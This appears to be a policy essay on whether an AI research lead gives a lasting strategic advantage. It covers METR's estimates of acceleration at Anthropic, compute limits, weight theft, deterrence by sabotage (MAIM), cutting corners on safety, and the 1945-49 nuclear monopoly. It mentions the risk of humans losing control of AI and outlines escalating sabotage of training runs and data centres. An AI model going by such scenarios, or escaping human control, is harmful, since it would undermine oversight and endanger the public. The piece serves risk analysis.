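Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount. In July, METR (2026) considered two explanations for an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. Coding might have become at least 23 times as fast, with researchers held up by their other work, or it might have sped up much less, with extra code being more valuable. In the first case, if a researcher had spent half their time coding, a 23-fold speedup in coding would make the whole job only 1.9 times as fast.

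Experiments also need chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, relays a blog post that applies this formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and the company also doubles its research compute, the pace doubles. On this basis, AI would account for 44 percentage points of Anthropic's 80% acceleration and additional research compute for the other 36, whereas METR credited AI with all of it. The exponents are assumptions, and the split changes if extra compute becomes more expensive as a company uses more of it.

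The shortage of compute makes a runaway acceleration less likely, but it gives a larger share of any acceleration to the country with more chips. By the same formula, a Chinese laboratory would progress only 1.46 times as fast if its AI tools doubled its labour but it could get no more chips.

### Theft, factories and control

Even a large research lead could shrink if the research leaked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level would stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state. They doubt that companies could reach level four or five within months.

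A country that stole the weights would still need chips to run them. In the illustration with 10,000 AI researchers, a country with a seventh of the compute could run only about 1,400. If research depends on how many copies work in parallel, theft would narrow the gap but not close it.

Slow fielding would also use up part of a research lead. Graylin argues that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) would have to use it untested in an all-out attack to benefit before its lead ran out, and would still face devastating retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues are less reassured. Some of the weapons they worry about, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, would need few factories. The delay in fielding weapons therefore weakens claims about the value of a short lead much more for drones and submarines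 than for hacking.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether any single step in AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which they define, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as enough superiority to dominate the world completely. Very advanced AI might defeat a rival that still had today's models but not one a step or two behind. The leader might need to be at, say, level 30 while its rival was at level 15. An automated research programme could open that gap quickly, but they think it would also raise the risk of humans losing control of the AI, and a government that had lost control would have no strategic advantage.

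METR's findings suggest that a month of lead is worth more than it was two years ago. They also give some reason to expect China's lag to grow if chip shortages hold back its research. A permanent lead would require other conditions, such as continued acceleration, tight security and weapons that can be built quickly, and there is no comparable evidence for these.

### Sabotage and pre-emption

Hendrycks and colleagues think China would act before it knew whether these conditions held. They argue that any state that came close to an AI monopoly would provoke its rivals to disable the project, and that the threat of sabotage should deter every state from seeking one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

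An attacker could begin by spying on a laboratory's internal messages, then secretly degrade a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. If that failed, it could bomb the site or threaten other targets. Protection would be difficult because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in.

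This reasoning suggests that a narrow gap is safer than a wide one, since nobody has a reason to risk war over a lead of a few months. But a government considering an attack will care about where the gap is heading as well as its present size. If Beijing concluded that American research was about to pull further ahead, it would have a reason to act while the two sides were still close. The country in the lead might be tempted to attack too. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States, then far ahead, seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

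*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what deterrence by sabotage would require. States would have to agree on, or at least announce, clear red lines, and be able to detect when a rival crossed them. They would also have to be able and willing to carry out the threatened sabotage. AI laboratories would need security strong enough to keep models from criminals but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage the work.

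The first of these conditions looks hard to meet. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and extensive internal data, and still could not tell whether progress had sped up by a tenth or almost threefold. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, so it could miss a real breakaway or attack because of an imagined one. Inspections would help. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI systems could carry them out without revealing commercial secrets, but acknowledge the idea is speculative.

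Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks that look like ordinary faults, since training runs often go wrong anyway and a hidden attack is less likely to start a war. But an attack that the victim mistakes for a fault delays one project without deterring the next. An open attack would make the threat clear, but at a much higher risk of war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current US-Chinese relations.

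An attack on one site might also achieve little. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, holds less than 8% of the world's AI compute, and a company can store copies of its weights and code elsewhere. MAIM is more plausible against one enormous project at a single site than against several companies with computers in many states. It may reduce the temptation to attempt a monopoly, but relying on it to keep a race stable would be unwise.

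### Cutting corners on safety

A race can be dangerous even if nobody attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials could come to accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times the three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton set as the acceptable limit before the first atomic test.

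A longer lead gives a country more time to be careful. A country seven months ahead could spend three months on extra safety tests and still be four months ahead, whereas a country one month ahead would fall behind if it did the same. But the leading country might not use the time this way. Hegseth's strategy for the Pentagon put speed before alignment even though the United States was ahead.

Faster research leaves less time for safety work in any case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled.

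Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice between racing and holding back as a game with invented payoffs. The table shows one country's payoffs, first as supporters of a race see them and then adjusted for catastrophic risks and for doubts about a decisive advantage.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 in both versions | 0 in both versions |
| Country races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

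In the first version, racing gives a better outcome whatever the rival does. In the revised version, racing brings no benefit if the rival holds back, so according to the paper it is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still better if the rival races and no worse if it holds back, so a government that took its rival's behaviour as given would still race.

Their conclusion depends on a further claim, that restraint by one country makes the other less likely to race. If the rival races with probability p after restraint and with probability q after a race begins, holding back gives an average of 3(1 − p) and racing gives 3 − 2q. Restraint is the better choice when:

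p < 2q/3

If a US race made a Chinese race certain, restraint would be the better choice as long as it lowered the chance of a Chinese race below two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that China was not yet racing towards AI that matches humans at everything, partly because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems. Graylin also favours restraint, because the two countries deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to each other's last move. Both arguments depend on each side being able to see what the other is doing, which is as hard for cooperation as for deterrence.

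### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

Graylin cites the US nuclear monopoly as a warning that decisive leads do not last. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American intelligence had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project had passed on the design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the American one.

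The monopoly also gave the United States less power than its leaders might have hoped. It did not keep Soviet forces out of eastern Europe or stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. One reason was that the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. A country with a highly capable AI model would be in a similar position if it lacked the chips to run many copies or the military units trained to use it. Some people argued for using the nuclear advantage before it disappeared. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, though the US government never carried any out.

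If a four-year nuclear monopoly did not give the United States lasting control, a partial lead of seven months in AI should give it much less. This assumes that AI progress continues at about its present speed. At the tenfold pace in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration, seven months would bring nearly six years of progress at the present rate, which is longer than the nuclear monopoly lasted.

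The comparison is also misleading about what happens when the follower catches up. Once the Soviet Union had enough bombs that could survive an attack, it could deter the United States without matching its arsenal. A government protecting its networks with a model seven months behind has no such guarantee, because the better model may find a way in that the older one missed. Nuclear weapons would still deter the most extreme uses of an AI lead, unless AI made those weapons vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that it might, for example by revealing the positions of submarines and mobile missile launchers.

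Rivals would also find an AI breakthrough harder to detect than a nuclear test. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days, and President Truman announced the explosion less than a month after it happened. A laboratory that automated its research could keep its models to itself, and its rival might learn of the breakthrough only when the laboratory's next release was much better than expected.
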